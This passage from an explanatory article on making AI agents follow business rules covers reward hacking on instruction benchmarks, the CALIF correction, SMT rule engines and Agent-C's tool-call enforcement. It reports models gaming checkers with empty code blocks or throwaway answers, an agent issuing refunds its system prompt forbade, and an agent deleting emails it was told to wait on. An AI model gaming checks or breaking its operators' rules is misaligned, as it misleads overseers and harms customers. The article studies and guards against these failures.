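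Models do this in ordinary tests too. One of Vasileva's constraints required code blocks, and 82.4% of the answers that passed contained empty ones, including every passing answer from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The checker didn't require any code in the blocks, so these answers satisfied the constraint as written.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, looked for the same problem in frontier models' IFBench answers. Three language models rated how well each answer dealt with the request, from 1 to 10. On one request without any constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the checker but scored 2.00 for quality. Across the frontier models, higher constraint scores tended to go with lower quality, so a shop that picks its model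 from an IFBench ranking could get one that meets the word limit but doesn't answer the request.

Some loss of quality comes from the constraint itself, so comparing models before and after training on the same constraints gives stronger evidence of reward hacking. In three pairs of published OLMo 3 models, the version with reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The researchers found the same in their own training runs. Quality also fell, by 1.26 points on average, on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraints before training, so the constraints can't explain that drop.

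Their diagnosis starts from Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, a constraint *c* and a response *y*,

*P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ *P*(*c* | *x*, *y*) · *P*(*y* | *x*)

The first factor on the right is high when the response satisfies the constraint, and the second is high when the response is a likely reply to the request alone. A checker measures only the first, so nothing in the training discourages responses that score low on the second.

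Adding the second factor directly to the reward fails in a different way, because the most predictable text is repetitive. When Yoon, Seo and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, the average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Their correction, CALIF, rewards a response for being about as likely as a normal answer, but no more. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without. Let *ℓ*₀ and *ℓ*₁ be the average log-probability per token of those two answers, given only the request, and let *v* be the share of constraints that a new response satisfies. The new response's reward then depends on its own average log-probability.

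| Log-probability of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below *ℓ*₀ | *v* |
| Between *ℓ*₀ and *ℓ*₁ | *v* + 0.1, if *v* is above 0 |
| Above *ℓ*₁ | 0 |

This doesn't require a second model to judge quality. The table gives averages over five small models, or modes of a model, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training | IFBench constraints satisfied | Quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
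| Checker only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved quality but kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction (7.7 of 18 points). Some of the other ten points were probably not worth having, since they came from answers like the five numbers. CALIF also beat the untrained models on 40 of 45 measures across three tests that score answers against written criteria, while checker-only training did so on 14.

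Pyatkin and colleagues had already tried a more obvious correction, in which a second model rated each response for general quality. Responses that satisfied a constraint earned an extra point if the rating was high and lost half a point if it wasn't. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score rose only from 25.5 before training to 30. Every remedy so far gives up some compliance to keep the answers useful. Nobody has shown how large that trade-off is for frontier models, because the training experiments used small ones.

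Most shops will never train a model, but they can apply the same lesson when they write a program that decides whether a draft needs a retry. A program that checks only for a maximum word count and a closing line will accept "Kettle. Free returns." Setting a minimum length, requiring a product feature or having a judge rate the drafts that pass would catch it.

### Letting a program apply the rule

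The shop can write its refund rule as code, pass in the facts and use the program's result, instead of relying on the model to judge whether $180 is less than $200. But somebody has to write the code, and real policies run to many pages.

Simpson and colleagues sell a system in which a language model reads the policy and writes each rule in a small, restricted language, citing the passage it came from. Software then compiles the rules into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold. To decide a case, the solver evaluates the formulas using the facts. The language model isn't involved in this step, so the same facts always produce the same decision, even if the model's developer changes the model.

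A chain such as "*A* is required, unless *B* applies, unless *C* revokes *B*, unless *D* overrides everything" becomes

approve = *A* ∨ (*B* ∧ ¬*C*) ∨ *D*

Each route to approval is a separate branch. An applicant who fails *A* can still qualify through *D*, and failing *A* doesn't affect how the solver evaluates *D*. Most of the models in these researchers' tests wrongly refused veteran pilots, but that error can't occur here unless the formula is wrong.

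Once the rules exist, each decision takes under a millisecond and costs almost nothing, compared with two to five seconds and about two cents for GPT-5.4. The expense is in writing the rules and having experts check them. Simpson and colleagues guarantee only that the last step, applying the formula, is correct. They acknowledge that the system may miss a relevant passage and that the model may turn a passage into the wrong formula.

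### The translation can lose meaning too

Turning a policy into code is another restatement, and it can go wrong in the same ways as a summary. The shop's refund rule was

(*a* ≤ 200) ∧ (*d* ≤ 30) ∧ ¬*g* ∧ (¬*o* ∨ *f*)

where *a* is the price, *d* the days since delivery, and *g*, *o* and *f* mean "gift card", "opened" and "faulty". Here are three plausible mistranslations of its English version:

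- "within 30 days" becomes *d* < 30, which excludes day 30
- "unless they are faulty" applies to the whole rule, so the formula ends with "∨ *f*" and any faulty item qualifies
- the exception disappears, leaving ¬*o* in the last bracket

The shop's four original cases expose all three.

| Case | Intended rule | Day 30 excluded | Fault overrides everything | No exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened headphones, working, day 12 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
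| Opened headphones, one side silent, day 12 | Refund | Refund | Refund | **Refuse** |
| Gift card, code does not work, day 3 | Refuse | Refuse | **Refund** | Refuse |
| Unopened kettle, day 30 | Refund | **Refuse** | Refund | Refund |

Each wrong formula fails exactly one case, and the first case catches none of them. A solver would apply any of these formulas consistently, so a mistake affects every customer it covers until somebody notices. A model that occasionally misreads the rule does less damage per mistake but is harder to correct than code, where fixing one symbol fixes every later decision.

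Test cases only catch mistakes that someone thought to test for. If two people, or two models, translate the policy into formulas separately, a solver can also search for a case in which one formula gives "refund" and the other "refuse". It would find day 30 even if nobody had thought to test it, but it would miss any mistake that both translations share.

The result also depends on whether the formula's inputs are correct. The shop's records contain the price, the delivery date and whether the item is a gift card. If the agent sets *f* to "true" because the customer wrote an angry message, the solver will approve the refund, so the value of *f* should come from a recorded inspection.

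### Enforcing the order of actions

A formula for a single decision can't express "check the headphones, then issue the refund", because the answer depends on what the agent has already done. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, handles rules of this kind. It keeps a log of every tool call the agent has made, with its inputs and results. When the agent proposes another call, a solver checks whether adding it to the log would break a rule. The headphones rule would look like this:

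for every refund of order *n* at time *t*, there is an inspection of order *n* at some time *s* < *t*

If the call would break the rule, Agent-C doesn't run it. With an open model, it goes back to the point where the call went wrong and has the model choose different tokens. This requires the full token probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders, so with their models Agent-C sends back an explanation of the problem and prompts the model again. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error and takes no action.

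The researchers tested it on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in simulated customer service. They counted a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model and setting | Followed the policy, without and with Agent-C | Completed the task, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
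| GPT-5, retail | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7%, 100% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3%, 100% | 17.3%, 35.8% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, since Agent-C blocks any call that would break its formal version of the policy. More interestingly, enforcement didn't stop agents from finishing their work, and it roughly doubled the number of tasks Qwen3-32B completed. Blocking a bad call seems to redirect the agent rather than end the job. Even so, the agents completed fewer than half of the airline tasks, because following the rules isn't enough to complete a task. Enforcement also made tasks with Qwen3-32B take 44% longer.

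Enforcement mattered most when the customer was trying to break the rules. In one case, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the PayPal refund even though its system prompt prohibited it. The model carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 retail cases with such customers, and in none when Agent-C enforced the rules in code. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better, but a block in code doesn't depend on the model's resistance.

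Agent-C checks only tool calls, so it wouldn't have stopped the airline agent from offering a forbidden cancellation. Rules about what the agent says need a separate check.

### How faithful these translations are

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language and compared the result with their own version. The two differed, mainly because the model had added unnecessary checks, but Qwen3-8B completed 42.11% of the tasks with either version. This is encouraging, though two versions can differ in many cases that don't come up in a hundred or so test conversations.

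Even the paper's examples, which experts wrote by hand, don't quite match their English originals. One formula is looser than the policy, which allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so by itself it would allow a refund to a gift card that doesn't exist or belongs to someone else. Another formula is stricter than the policy, which says the agent must first identify the customer "by email or name+zip". The formula accepts only email, so it would block a customer who gave a name and zip code. The complete specification or the tools themselves may deal with both mismatches.

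The perfect score that Simpson and colleagues report for their engine on their own 225 scenarios is weak evidence of accurate translation. For the 56 scenarios on knowledge of life in the UK, they calculated the expected answers with the same formula that the engine applied. Their results on LegalBench are more useful because other people wrote those questions and answers. The system's model wrote rules for nine tasks using the benchmark's descriptions, a few test cases and, for some tasks, expert guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then extracted the facts of each case for the solver.

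| Tasks | Cases | Engine | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that the researchers chose | 99 | 97% | 76% | 89% |
| Six drawn at random | 850 | 94.6% | 93.6% | 93.1% |

The engine's lead is large on the tasks the researchers picked for their nested conditions and small on the randomly chosen ones, most of which ask only whether a passage belongs to a category. That is roughly what one would hope for from a system designed for complicated rules, but the large lead rests on 99 cases. The engine still got 49 of the 949 cases wrong, and the totals don't show whether the errors came from the formula or the extracted facts. Using a model to extract the facts also loses much of the saving in time and money.

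There is little outside evidence on translation into formal rules, and the closest comparisons give mixed results. For LogicIFEval, o4-mini translated in the opposite direction, from code to prose, and human reviewers judged 97% of the descriptions complete and correct. But policies, unlike code, leave some things undecided. All seven models in Devanathan and colleagues' test invented something plausible to fill a gap in a company's documents, and the 52 programmers who automated a speed limit disagreed widely even without a language model. Models may well be good at translating clear rules and bad at noticing unclear ones. If so, the shop's own test cases are the main protection.

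### A procedure for one rule

Suppose the shop wants to add its clearance exception, under which it refuses opened, faulty items that it sold as seen.

1. Write the cases before the sentence. Include two pairs of opened, faulty headphones, only one of which the shop sold as seen, and an unopened clearance item. If colleagues disagree about a case, settle it now. Agents in Huang, Li and colleagues' tests complied about half as often when the wording left a constraint's scope or application open, and they mostly didn't ask.

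2. Put whatever the records can decide into code. The sales record shows whether an item was a clearance sale, so a program can block the payment. Without enforcement, GPT-5 broke the policy in 29% of Kamath and colleagues' airline tasks. Run the cases through the code as well, since the translation may be wrong.

3. Keep the rule in the system prompt too, so that the agent can explain a refusal. Try two or three plain wordings on the model that will use them. Claude Sonnet 5's compliance with one coding rule varied by more than 50 points between wordings.

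4. Run every case at least five times, and then again without the rule. A case that fails only sometimes is a candidate for retries. One that always fails needs a new sentence or more code. If the agent behaves the same without the rule, the sentence isn't doing anything.

5. If sessions are long, force a compaction halfway through a batch and repeat the test. The agent with an instruction to wait for approval deleted emails only after compaction.

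6. Read some of the replies that passed. The checker was satisfied with DeepSeek V4 Pro's five numbers.

7. Save the cases and rerun them whenever the policy, the prompt, the model or the model that writes the summaries changes. Rerun them every month or so even if nothing seems to have changed. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the spacecraft cases within a few weeks under the same name, and the next change could go the other way.
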